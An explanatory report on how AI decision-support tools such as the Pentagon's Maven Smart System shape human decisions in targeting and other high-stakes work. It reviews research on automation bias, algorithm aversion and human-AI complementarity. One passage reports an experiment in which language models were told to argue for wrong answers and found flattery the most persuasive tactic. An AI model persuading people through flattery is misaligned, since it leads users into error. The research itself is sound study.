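# How AI Decision Support Changes Human Decisions in Military and Other High-Stakes Organisations

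## What decision-support systems do in high-stakes organisations

A decision-support system is software that gives a person an analysis, prediction, ranking or recommendation and leaves the decision to that person. Doctors use them to read scans, judges to estimate how likely a defendant is to return to court, grid operators to spot faults, and military staffs to find targets and compare ways of attacking them. They all work in high-stakes organisations, meaning those whose errors can kill, injure or imprison people, or cut off essential services.

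*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates the first decision-support systems to the 1970s, when developers built them from intricate decision trees. These older tools apply fixed rules. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a program that uses an aircraft's fuel and speed to calculate how far it can fly. The same inputs always yield the same answer, and anyone who doubts the answer can redo the calculation. Many newer systems instead use machine learning, in which developers feed a model large numbers of examples and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal settings until its outputs fit them. Nobody writes down the rule the model follows, so an analyst who doubts an output often cannot trace how it arose and has to check it some other way.

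### The Maven Smart System, from sensor to strike

Project Maven began in April 2017 as a Pentagon effort to label drone video automatically. Human analysts had previously gone through such video by hand. Nadibaidze and colleagues report that US drones in the Middle East had gathered more than 4 million hours of footage by 2019. Google supplied early technology but left in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a US data-software company, later built the Maven Smart System, a platform that covers every step from sensor to strike. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, a headquarters for rapid deployments, refined it in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) classifies Maven as an AI-based decision-support system. Probasco's team interviewed members of the corps and watched one of the exercises in June 2023.

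Suppose an enemy missile launcher stands at the edge of a wood. A satellite photographs it and a drone films it. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, drawing on Palantir's public demonstrations, reports that Maven has more than 150 data sources, including radar, infrared sensors, intercepted signals and location data. Computer-vision models then process the images. Developers trained these models on millions of pictures in which people had marked the vehicles, buildings and weapons. On the user's screen, a yellow box marks the launcher as a potential target, and blue boxes mark friendly forces and places that troops must not strike.

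An intelligence analyst looks at the highlighted image and decides whether the object in the box is a launcher. In the exercises Probasco describes, staff then determine its location, narrow the candidates to lawful and valid targets, rank them by priority and assign them to firing units. The software passes the request between desks and helps users choose a weapon. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes Pentagon demonstrations in which a user selects a detected target and compares nearby aircraft or launchers by time to strike, distance and fuel. Palantir has also shown an "AI Asset Tasking Recommender" that proposes which weapon to use on which target.

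Someone in the chain of command approves the strike, and the order goes to the unit that will fire. According to the U.S. Department of War, an artillery brigade in one Scarlet Dragon exercise received targeting data through Maven while it practised loading a rocket launcher onto a transport plane and deploying it. In a speech that MeriTalk (2024) reported, Brigadier General John Cogbill, then the corps's deputy commander, described the original purpose as taking in data, running machine learning on it to find potential targets, and passing those digitally to a shooter.

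After the strike, feedback can come from two sources. Drones film the effects, analysts assess the damage, and Maven stores their assessments. Users also report faults in the models. Soldiers told Probasco's team that they had noticed one algorithm performing worse as the weather changed and had worked with the developers to improve it. The corps ran development in 90-day cycles timed to its exercises, which made such repairs quick.

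Neither path guarantees ground truth, meaning the facts needed to check a prediction or decision later. Damage assessment can show that a strike destroyed a vehicle, but it may not establish whether the vehicle was a launcher or a lorry. A detection that an analyst dismissed may never be checked again. Hospitals are often better able to obtain ground truth, since a biopsy can confirm or refute a model's finding on a scan.

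Outsiders have few ways to check how well the system works. Frank Whitworth, who directed the intelligence agency then in charge of Maven's models, claimed in 2024 that the models met or exceeded human performance at detecting, classifying and tracking objects. But Cogbill, whose soldiers used the system, gave it a "C", according to AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps' 'Tricky' AI Journey*.

Even so, the Pentagon has spread Maven quickly, partly because officials say it lets a small staff handle many more targets. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reported a five-year contract to extend it to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the top-level headquarters that direct US operations. By March 2026 every combatant command used it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). That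 month Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make it a "program of record", a status that brings stable, long-term funding. *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters report published by Newsmax, quotes his aim of making AI-enabled decision-making "the cornerstone of our strategy". US forces were using Maven by then in their war with Iran, in which a strike hit a school in Minab.

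James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, gave the largest count of Maven users. In September 2026 he said that the system had more than 100,000 users, up from about 50,000 in January (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Other counts conflict with his and with each other. Tom's Hardware reported a little over 20,000 active users in March 2026, four times the number two years earlier, but Palantir's chief technology officer had told Congress in 2024 that there were already "tens of thousands". Some of these counts may have included all accounts, and others only people who log in regularly. The Marine Corps figure is firmer. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some 5,500 Marines used the system in one month of summer 2026, before an agreement of 1 October opened it to every Marine command.

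Many of these users probably never work on targeting. The Marines now file their routine situation reports through a Maven application. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, lists logistics, force readiness and budget data among the new uses (ExecutiveGov, *Cameron Stanley*). He also says Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*).

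### Kinds of output

Nadibaidze and colleagues sort military systems by whether their designers built them to describe a situation, predict what will happen, or prescribe an action. A slightly finer division helps in comparing armies with hospitals and courts, because each form of output leaves the person with a different task.

| Output | Example | What it leaves to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A box around a vehicle in drone video, or around a shadow on a lung scan | Deciding whether the label is right, whether the object matters and what to do; noticing what has no box |
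| Risk score | A number for how likely a defendant is to miss a court date | Choosing the score at which to act, and what a high score justifies |
| Ranked list | Targets or patients in order of priority | Deciding how far down the list to go, and whether the ordering suits the case |
| Recommended action | A particular weapon for a particular target | Accepting, changing or refusing it; thinking of options that the screen does not show |
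| Drafted text or plan | An intelligence summary or an outline of an operation | Checking each statement, and finding what the draft omits |

Militaries have used risk scores too. Skynet, a programme of the US National Security Agency, reportedly analysed phone records from Pakistan and scored people on how closely their movements and contacts resembled those of couriers for terrorist groups. Nadibaidze and colleagues add that such scores were probably only one part of how the US identified targets. The scores measured only resemblance, so someone still had to decide how much resemblance justified which response.

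Drafting text is the newest function. Wood and colleagues note that vendors advertise large language models, the technology behind chatbots, for writing briefings and reports. Maven's users can also ask it questions in ordinary English. In April 2026 Anthropic's model Claude provided this feature, but Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the arrangement was ending because Anthropic would not allow the model to be used for fully automated strikes.

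One product can deliver all five outputs, and Maven comes close, so "AI in the military" is too broad a category to study as a whole. Wood and colleagues argue that criticism of one type of system often doesn't apply to another. Experimental results call for the same caution, because a finding about people who check boxes drawn on an image may have little bearing on people who edit a drafted plan.

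### The line between advice and an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross definition that Nadibaidze and colleagues use. With a decision-support system, a person selects or approves the target. Palantir describes Maven as decision support and says that humans remain responsible for choosing and approving targets. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, relied on Maven for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria. Its chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said afterwards, in 2024, that Maven helped to find potential targets, but that people double-checked its recommendations and the software did not decide to strike.

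The definition depends on who makes the choice, so similar vision software counts as decision support when it draws a box around an object for an analyst, but not when it guides a munition that has lost contact with its operator. The definition also sets no minimum for what the person contributes. An officer still counts as the decision-maker after taking only a few seconds to approve a target that software has found, ranked and matched to a weapon. Nadibaidze and colleagues worry that such an officer becomes a "rubber stamp", and they stress that having a human in the loop doesn't guarantee any particular quality of human involvement. Establishing whether officers do behave this way requires evidence about what people do with advice.

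### Prediction and judgement

In *Prediction Machines*, the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb treat machine learning as a cheap source of prediction, in the statistical sense of using available information to fill in missing information. Identifying a blurred vehicle is prediction in this sense, even though it isn't about the future. They use "judgement" more narrowly than in everyday speech, to mean specifying payoffs, or how much each possible outcome matters. *Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020) applies this scheme to armed forces. It divides a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action, and matches these steps to the "OODA loop" of military doctrine (observe, orient, decide, act).

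A little arithmetic separates the two ideas. Say that a model puts the probability that a building is a weapons store at 90 per cent. Let V be the value of destroying a real store and H the harm of destroying something else. With p for the probability, the expected gain from a strike exceeds the expected harm only if

p × V > (1 − p) × H,

which puts the break-even probability at H / (H + V). A commander who rates the harm at four times the value breaks even at 80 per cent and would strike. One who rates it at nineteen times the value breaks even at 95 per cent and would hold fire. Both have the same prediction in front of them. Real commanders do not have a free hand with the weights, since rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict restrict them, but those rules too are human judgements that no quantity of drone footage will produce.

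The same distinction applies in medicine. Goldfarb and Lindsay suggest that when a diagnosis leads to one clear treatment, a developer could write that treatment into the software, leaving the doctor little to add. But patients with the same diagnosis of diabetes, depression or hypertension may need different treatments, so it makes sense to show the prediction to a doctor who can weigh the particular case.

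Goldfarb and Lindsay (2021) argue in *Prediction and Judgment* that when prediction becomes easier, organisations need more judgement, just as people want more butter when bread gets cheaper. They expect software to take over tasks with plentiful data and clear goals, such as logistics. When the goal is clear but data are sparse, automation is dangerous because the machine acts on bad predictions, which can lead to targeting errors. They see a place for decision support in intelligence work and planning, where data are plentiful but the judgements are hard. Strategy and command stay with people because the data are poor and the judgements are hard. They also warn that the good data and clear judgement that automated prediction depends on may be missing in war.

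Prediction and judgement are harder to separate in real software than on paper. Before a yellow box can appear on the screen, somebody has to choose how confident the model must be. Lowering that threshold produces more false alarms but misses fewer real launchers. Setting it therefore requires judgement in the economists' sense, because somebody has to weigh a miss against a false alarm. An engineer may have done this months before the analyst sat down. A tool that compares weapons by time, distance and fuel also depends on somebody's judgement that these are the right things to compare. Goldfarb and Lindsay call it an open question, for any given system, who makes the motivating judgements and when. The closer an output is to a recommendation or a finished plan, the more of those judgements somebody has made before the person with the authority to decide sees it.

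### Following and rejecting advice

Reliance is how far a person's final decision follows the system's advice, and an override is a decision that goes against that advice. When advice is simply right or wrong, there are four possible results: the person follows right advice, follows wrong advice, overrides right advice, or overrides wrong advice.

| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
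|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Correct decision | Error that the system could have prevented; algorithm aversion leads here |
| **Advice is wrong** | Error that the person failed to catch; automation bias leads here | Justified override |

Automation bias means following a system more than its accuracy warrants. A person makes an error of commission by acting on wrong advice, for instance by approving a strike on a lorry that the software has labelled a launcher. A person makes an error of omission by failing to act because the system gave no alert, as when an analyst misses a launcher hidden under a net because the software did not flag it. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a system's advice even though it is more accurate than one's own judgement. Calibrated reliance means following advice when it is likely to be right and rejecting it when it is likely to be wrong.

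A single error does not prove either bias. Someone who follows a system that is right 90 times in 100 will make ten errors, and may still have had no better option. A high rate of overrides does not show that the human check works, either. If a reviewer rejects one in ten of that system's yes-or-no recommendations at random, then out of every 100 the reviewer will, on average, reject nine correct ones and one wrong one, leaving 82 correct final decisions instead of 90. The check improves joint accuracy, the accuracy of person and system together, only if the person can tell good advice from bad, which usually takes some information or skill that the model lacks.

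An organisation can fill in the table only if somebody finds out afterwards which advice was right. Without that information, it can count how often its staff agreed with the software, but not how often they were right to agree.

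## How people weigh a machine's advice, and when that improves accuracy

Much of the laboratory evidence on advice comes from a simple procedure that psychologists call the judge-advisor system. A participant (the judge) answers a question, sees an adviser's answer, and then answers again. Experimenters can choose questions whose answers they already know, which most armies and courts cannot do, so they can measure both how much the advice changed the participant's answer and whether the change improved it.

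### Weight on advice

When the answers are numbers, researchers usually measure reliance by the weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose an analyst estimates from a photograph that a convoy has 40 vehicles. The software counts 60, and she settles on 46. She has moved 6 vehicles out of a possible 20, so her weight on advice is 0.3. The weight would be 0 if she had ignored the software and 1 if she had adopted its count. Yes-or-no questions don't allow partial moves, so for those many researchers use the "switch fraction", which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as how often people change their initial answer to adopt the advice.

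Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, report that people usually give each other's advice a weight of 30 to 35 per cent, meaning that they move about a third of the way from their own answer towards the adviser's. The researchers note that someone advised by a randomly chosen person should generally average the two answers, which is a weight of 50 per cent. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 346 results and found that people give more weight to advisers who seem better. People moved 32 per cent of the way towards advisers whose descriptions suggested poor advice, 37 per cent when the descriptions were neutral and 48 per cent when they suggested good advice.

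An average weight may conceal a mixture of strategies, a warning that *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* repeats from the psychologists Soll and Larrick. If seven analysts in ten ignore the software and the other three copy it, their average weight is 0.3, although nobody moved 30 per cent of the way towards its advice or combined it with their own judgement.

*Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* gives two explanations for why people discount advice, and both could be true. People anchor on the first number they thought of, and they know the reasons for their own answer but not the adviser's. *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* casts doubt on conceit as a third explanation. Its participants received feedback after every trial, and in one experiment the researchers told them their own and the adviser's attributes.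 Participants adapted sensibly to better and worse advisers, but they still leaned towards their own judgement and on average missed 13 per cent of the accuracy they could have gained.

### The best weight

Whether 0.3 is too low depends on how accurate the machine is and whether it tends to make the same mistakes as the person. Let h be the standard deviation of the person's errors (roughly their typical size), m the standard deviation of the machine's errors, and r the correlation between the two sets of errors. The correlation is 0 when the person's error on a case does not help predict the machine's, and 1 when the errors rise and fall in step. Assume that neither the person nor the machine consistently errs in one direction.

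If the person puts weight w on the advice, the final error is (1 − w) times the person's error plus w times the machine's. The variance of that mixture (the square of its standard deviation) is

(1 − w)²h² + w²m² + 2w(1 − w)·r·h·m.

The best weight is the one that makes this variance as small as possible. Setting its derivative with respect to w to zero gives

w = (h² − r·h·m) / (h² + m² − 2·r·h·m).

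*Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the forecasting literature, traces the rule to Bates and Granger's 1969 work on how best to combine pairs of forecasts.

Suppose the analyst's counts have a standard deviation of 10 vehicles and the software's counts have a standard deviation of 6. The table shows the typical error of her final count for several weights.

| Weight on the software's count | Errors unrelated (r = 0) | Errors correlated (r = 0.6) |
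|---|---|---|
| 0 (analyst alone) | 10 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 7.2 | 8.2 |
| 0.5 | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| 0.74 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| 1 (software alone) | 6 | 6 |

If the errors are unrelated, the best weight for the software is 100/136, or about 0.74, and the combined error falls to about 5.1, lower than either error alone. The analyst is much less accurate than the software, but her count should still get about a quarter of the weight because her errors partly cancel the software's. If she gives the software the customary 0.3, her error is 7.2, which is better than her own count but worse than the software's. To beat the software, she would have to give it a weight above about 0.47.

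With r = 0.6 the product r·h·m is 36, and the best weight is 64/64, or 1. The analyst should use the software's count alone. Her own count can't improve on it, though it would still be useful if the software broke down. In general this happens when r equals m/h, so the more accurate the machine is compared with the person, the less correlation it takes to make the person's estimate redundant. At still higher correlations the best weight is above 1, which puts the best estimate on the far side of the advice from the analyst's own. Few analysts are likely to go that far.

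Correlated errors often come from shared information. If trees hide part of the convoy, the analyst and the software are likely to miss the same vehicles, and a second look at the same photograph won't help much. A count from an observer beside the road would help, even if it were inaccurate, because the trees wouldn't cause the observer's mistakes.

People may not notice this overlap. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who treats the machine's answer as more independent of their own than it is. When the two share little information, the pair does better than either alone, unless the machine is good enough to do better by itself. With moderate overlap, the pair does better than either alone only in a middle range of machine quality, because misusing a weak machine's advice does more harm than its information does good. With enough overlap, the pair never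 does better than both.

All this assumes that h, m and r are known. Estimating them takes a record of past cases with known answers, and even forecasters, who have such records, struggle to estimate the correlations. Bates and Granger advised leaving the correlations out when estimates of them are poor, and *Forecast combinations* reports that later comparisons supported this advice.

Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, asked when some rule for using a machine's predictions would guarantee an improvement over ignoring them, even if the person doesn't know how closely those predictions track the truth. If the person's errors and the machine's are unrelated or tend to offset each other, the person only needs to be sure that the machine is informative to some minimum degree. If the errors are positively correlated, a guarantee requires a better machine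 or a less accurate person, in proportion to the correlation. They then compared human predictions with those of large language models on forecasting and social-science questions, and found that their errors were positively correlated. Telling the models to focus on factors that others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not reliably remove it.

### Recognising when to depart from the advice

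The formula applies one weight to every case. Calibrated reliance can do better, because the weight then varies from case to case.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in which participants from the same pool did different tasks, using the same interface and software that was 73 per cent accurate on each. People spotting fake hotel reviews were 55 per cent accurate alone and 69 per cent accurate with the software, which was worse than the software alone. People identifying birds in photographs were 81 per cent accurate alone and 90 per cent accurate with the software, so the combination beat both.

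Out of every hundred cases, the software gets 73 right and 27 wrong, so a person using it beats the software alone only if they correct more wrong answers than they spoil right ones. People using the software got 17 more cases right than it did alone on the birds but 4 fewer on the reviews, although its advice had helped them a good deal there. Vaccaro and her co-authors suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves, but the experiment did not measure this ability separately.

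Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a person and a machine together to outperform either alone, based on the ability of either to identify and correct the other's errors. They also find that the pair can succeed despite automation bias, as long as the person and the machine make errors on different cases.

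A person therefore helps by knowing something the machine does not and recognising when it matters. For example, an analyst may know that the enemy often parks wooden decoys at a certain crossroads. This helps only if she remembers it when a yellow box appears there, and it does harm if it makes her doubt the boxes everywhere else.

### What moves reliance

People judge software partly by the mistakes they have seen it make. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked 361 people to act as business school admissions officers. Participants used past students' application data to estimate how well each student had done compared with classmates. The researchers had built a statistical model that did the same task more accurately than the participants. About a quarter of the participants first watched the model make 15 forecasts and learned the true results. Others made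 15 forecasts themselves, did both, or skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten more students, at a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

People who had seen the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform them. This held in all five studies, including one in which the alternative was another participant's forecasts. According to Dietvorst and colleagues, people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake.

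Logg and colleagues seemed to find the reverse. They asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, then showed them advice of 163 pounds and let them guess again. The advice was the average of many earlier guesses, so the researchers could truthfully credit it either to other people or to an algorithm that had processed people's estimates. Participants gave the advice a weight of 0.45 when they thought it came from an algorithm, compared with 0.30 when they thought it came from people. People also preferred algorithmic advice when predicting the popularity of songs and whom a stranger would find attractive. Other researchers, asked to predict the result of the attraction experiment, expected people to prefer human advice.

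The two papers' findings conflict less than their titles suggest. Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, and Dietvorst's participants who had seen no forecasts also chose the model more often than themselves, as Logg and colleagues point out. People seem to start with a fair amount of trust in software and withdraw it when they see errors. The form of the question also matters. Dietvorst's participants had to hand over all ten decisions to the model or none, and in Logg's experiments the preference for algorithms weakened when the alternative was the participant's own estimate. Professional forecasters also relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

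Even 0.45 was too low in hindsight, because the person in the photograph weighed 164 pounds. Participants could hardly have known that, but it means people can prefer advice from algorithms to advice from other people and still use both too little.

A machine's errors can only put people off its advice if they notice them, and noticing takes attention. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of research on automated aids in aviation, medicine and the military. They attributed over-reliance to where people direct their attention, and concluded that people skip independent checks most when their mental workload is high.

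The effort of checking must matter too. An analyst can see at once whether a yellow box surrounds a lorry, but to check one sentence in an intelligence summary, she may have to find and read the original reports. If checking an output takes as long as producing it by hand, the software saves time only for people who leave some outputs unchecked.

The same reasoning explains how a more accurate system can lead to more missed errors. The number of missed errors is the number the software makes multiplied by the share that the person fails to catch. Suppose one system makes 10 errors in 100 cases and a wary user catches 6 of them, leaving 4. Its replacement makes only 5 errors in 100 cases. Because the user encounters errors half as often, they become less wary and catch only 1 in 10, leaving an average of 4.5.

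These numbers are invented, and with a smaller drop in vigilance the better system would still give better results. A user who checks less isn't necessarily careless, because each check takes the same effort as before and is half as likely to find an error. Campagner and colleagues report a related effect in data, which they call a "dominance trap": when an algorithm is much stronger than the people using it, they correct it less, and people and algorithm together become less likely to outperform the algorithm alone.

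### Two tests of joint accuracy

In the hotel-review experiment, people and software together scored 69 per cent, 14 points better than people alone and 4 points worse than the software alone. Whether the combination worked therefore depends on the comparison. Vaccaro and colleagues use "human augmentation" for cases where the pair does better than the person alone, and "human-AI synergy" for cases where it does better than both the person alone and the machine alone. In the notation of *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), where L stands for error, synergy requires L(pair) to be smaller than both L(human) and L(AI).

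Augmentation is the easier test to pass. In the convoy example, the analyst improves on her own count if she gives the software's count any weight above zero, even when their errors are correlated. Giving good software to a less accurate judge and persuading that judge to move slightly towards its advice can therefore be enough to report a success.

Comparing people's decisions with and without the tool is the right test for some purposes. Where the law requires a judge to decide, the court cannot let the software decide alone, so it needs to know whether judges do better with the tool than without it. But someone who defends human approval as a safeguard against the software's mistakes is claiming that a person using the software does better than the software alone. Only a comparison with the software alone can support that claim, and many evaluations don't include one.

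Average accuracy can still be the wrong measure, because some errors are much worse than others. For example, software alone might make 50 errors in 1,000 cases, two of them fatal, while the software and a human reviewer together make 60, none of them fatal. The pair fails the synergy test on accuracy, but most people would want the reviewer. Vaccaro and colleagues accept this point and suggest measures that weight each kind of error by how serious it is.

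Their own meta-analysis, which pooled the results of earlier experiments statistically, applied both tests. They searched for studies published between January 2020 and June 2023 that reported the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified, and these contained 106 experiments and 370 results. To compare tasks as different as reading scans and writing text, they converted each result to Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores, with a correction for small samples. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

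Human-AI pairs did better than people alone by 0.64, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.74. They did worse than the better of the two working alone by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39). So the AI usually helped the people, but on the measures in these experiments, using only the stronger of the two would usually have been better still.

Results varied widely around the average, and the largest difference depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Where people did better, the pair beat both by 0.46. Where the AI did better, the pair fell short of the AI by 0.54. The bird task is an example of the first case, and the hotel reviews are an example of the second.

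Results also varied by type of task. In decision tasks, which meant choosing from a fixed set of options, pairs scored 0.27 below the better party working alone. In creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, they scored 0.19 above. The gain for creation is based on only 34 results and could be zero, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant. The researchers suggest that creation tasks divide naturally, with the person supplying an idea and the software filling in the routine parts. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the software each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers. Only three experiments assigned each a separate part of the task in advance. On average, pairs in those experiments outperformed the better party, but there was too little evidence to draw a conclusion.

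On average, showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference, though designers have put a lot of work into both.

There are reasons to doubt that the overall figure applies everywhere. The experimenters mostly built their own tasks, and many participants were crowdworkers or students. The analysis deliberately excluded tasks that neither a person nor a machine can do alone. Choosing the better of the person and the machine after seeing their scores also makes the synergy test slightly harder to pass, because luck inflates the higher score. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the researchers found no overall effect in either direction when they restricted the analysis to studies from 2022 and 2023.

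More than 95 per cent of the systems gave their input to a person who made the final decision. Some researchers think this "second opinion" design is the problem. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) argue that software can also help by pointing out an odd feature of a case or prompting someone to consider an alternative, and that counting accepted and rejected recommendations would miss these effects.

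### What language models change

An update by the same team suggests that newer AI was not closing the gap, even though the missing effect in the later studies could have meant that it was. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) looked only at generative AI, which produces text or images, and used an almost entirely new set of experiments.

| | 2024 meta-analysis | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
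| AI in the experiments | Mostly not generative | Generative |
| Pair compared with person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Pair compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Results behind the second comparison | 370 | 171 |

The update contains 1,955 results from 420 papers, but fewer than a tenth of them come with a score for the AI alone. Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduces the shortfall to 0.20. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. A second AI system audited separate samples and agreed with 90 per cent of the screening decisions and 83 per cent of the decisions on full papers. The researchers describe their checks as a sanity check and call for larger independent audits.

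In the update, dividing the work between person and AI was associated with better results on both tests. The 2024 evidence had been too limited to show this either way. Explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. Both findings are exploratory, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed from the rest in other ways.

People may also give more weight to advice from language models than they have traditionally given to advice from each other. In a forecasting experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), participants saw forecasts from a personal AI and an enterprise's AI. They gave about a third of the weight to their own first estimate and about two thirds to the AI forecasts. This isn't strictly comparable with the usual 0.3 for human advice, because there were two advisers and the statistical method gave more influence to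 rounds in which the advice was far from the first estimate.

People can prefer a machine's advice even when it does not change their decisions. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports an experiment in which people decided how much money to give to charity after talking to a language model, another person or nobody. They preferred the model's advice, but donations did not differ between the three groups. Giving to charity is a question of values with no correct answer, so the result may not apply to tasks that have one, such as counting vehicles.

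For questions that have correct answers, what people learn after the conversation seems to matter more than anything they can pick up during it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for, so that it argued for the right answer every time with some participants, half the time with others, and never with the rest.

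When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable assistant persuaded them 67 per cent of the time and the unreliable one 21 per cent. Without that feedback, the assistant that was always right persuaded them 38 per cent of the time and the one that was always wrong 48 per cent, but the researchers do not treat this difference as real. Trust started high and fell only when participants saw evidence of mistakes, much as in Dietvorst's experiments.

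The same team compared a language model with human advisers, giving participants feedback in both cases. Participants followed the model's advice 83 per cent of the time and the human advisers' 65 per cent. A good track record also helped the model more than the human advisers. A model that argued its case in conversation was far more persuasive than a single line stating which answer was correct. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success.

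Jones and colleagues deliberately chose hard questions. Students in a preliminary test got 47 per cent of them right, when guessing would have given 50 per cent, so the participants had little knowledge to help them recognise a false argument. Specialists working in their own field should do better, but measuring how much better would require experiments with specialists.

Feedback also helps account for the mixed record of explanations. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that most of the experiments never told participants the outcomes of their decisions. Those that did showed somewhat higher synergy, though the paper calls this result tentative. Explanations were associated with positive synergy when participants also received feedback, and with negative synergy when they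 did not. A plausible reason is that people who learn the outcomes can work out which explanations tend to accompany wrong answers. Without the outcomes, they can judge only the quality of the argument, and language models can argue fluently for either side.

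## Experiments with soldiers, cadets and officers

Most participants in the experiments described so far were students, online workers or other members of the public. Few researchers have run similar tests with military personnel. The published results suggest that soldiers and cadets are warier of software than many critics of military AI expect. But these experiments used pictures, video clips and questionnaires, and none observed participants at work.

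### Identifying aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave a military task to 9,000 civilian adults, 1,000 each from the United States, Australia, Britain, France, Sweden, Russia, China, Japan and South Korea. Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an adversary's by features such as wing and tail shape. They practised on five clear pictures, with feedback after each. Then they judged ten more in which part of the aircraft was hidden, with 7 or 10 seconds for each.

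After most of these answers, a "team member" offered advice, and participants could keep their answer or change it. The text described this adviser as either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right. They measured reliance by how often participants switched answers, which happened in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. Participants switched more often for the human than for the algorithm when the adviser was described as well tested, but more often for the algorithm when the adviser was described as still in testing.

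Horowitz and Kahn expected reliance on AI to rise and then fall as people knew more about it. They drew on the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject tend to overestimate their grasp of it. On this theory, people who know nothing about AI distrust it, beginners trust it too much, and experts know when to question it. To test this, they gave each participant an AI background score between 0 and 1, based on a short quiz and questions about familiarity and experience. Their model predicted that people with the lowest score would switch to an algorithm's answer 20 per cent of the time. The predicted rate peaked at 25 per cent for people with more background and fell to 16 per cent for those with the highest score.

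There is little evidence for the top of the curve. The average score was 0.23, and only 25 of some 9,000 people answered both quiz questions correctly. A calculation from the published coefficients (not made in the paper) suggests that the 16 per cent figure is for a perfect score of 1, which nobody achieved. For the highest score in the summary statistics, 0.86, the same calculation gives about 19 per cent, nearly the same as for people who knew nothing.

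We also can't tell from the switching rate whether people relied on the algorithm too much. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers on five practice pictures, and guessing would have given 2.5. Someone who is guessing would do no worse by following a well-tested algorithm, so given what the participants had been told, many of them arguably switched too little. But the advice was right only about half the time, so following it would not have helped them.

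The appendix gives a better measure of calibration, the share of switches to an algorithm's answer that corrected a mistake instead of creating one. Among people who had done badly in practice, this share was about 50 per cent for those with little AI background and nearly 70 per cent for those with the most. Knowing about AI may therefore have helped people choose when to follow an algorithm, even if it had little effect on how often they did.

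### West Point cadets and civilians

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the task in May 2025 with cadets at West Point, the academy that trains US Army officers. The director of a compulsory course emailed 529 cadets and offered a tiny amount of course credit, and 236 completed the survey. The researchers compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

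The researchers looked at the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the answer. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and civilians in 9.0 per cent, which the researchers classed as automation bias. Cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and civilians in 45.1 per cent, which they classed as algorithm aversion. They concluded that cadets were less likely than civilians to follow bad advice but just as likely to reject good advice.

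The second half of that conclusion is doubtful. According to the paper, the analysis counts only cases in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the published totals don't fit this. If 236 cadets each did five easier rounds and received AI advice in 44 per cent of them, that makes 519 rounds with advice, close to the published total of 516. The same calculation for the civilians gives 1,580, against a published total of 1,592. So the totals appear to cover every easier round with AI advice, including those in which the AI agreed with the participant.

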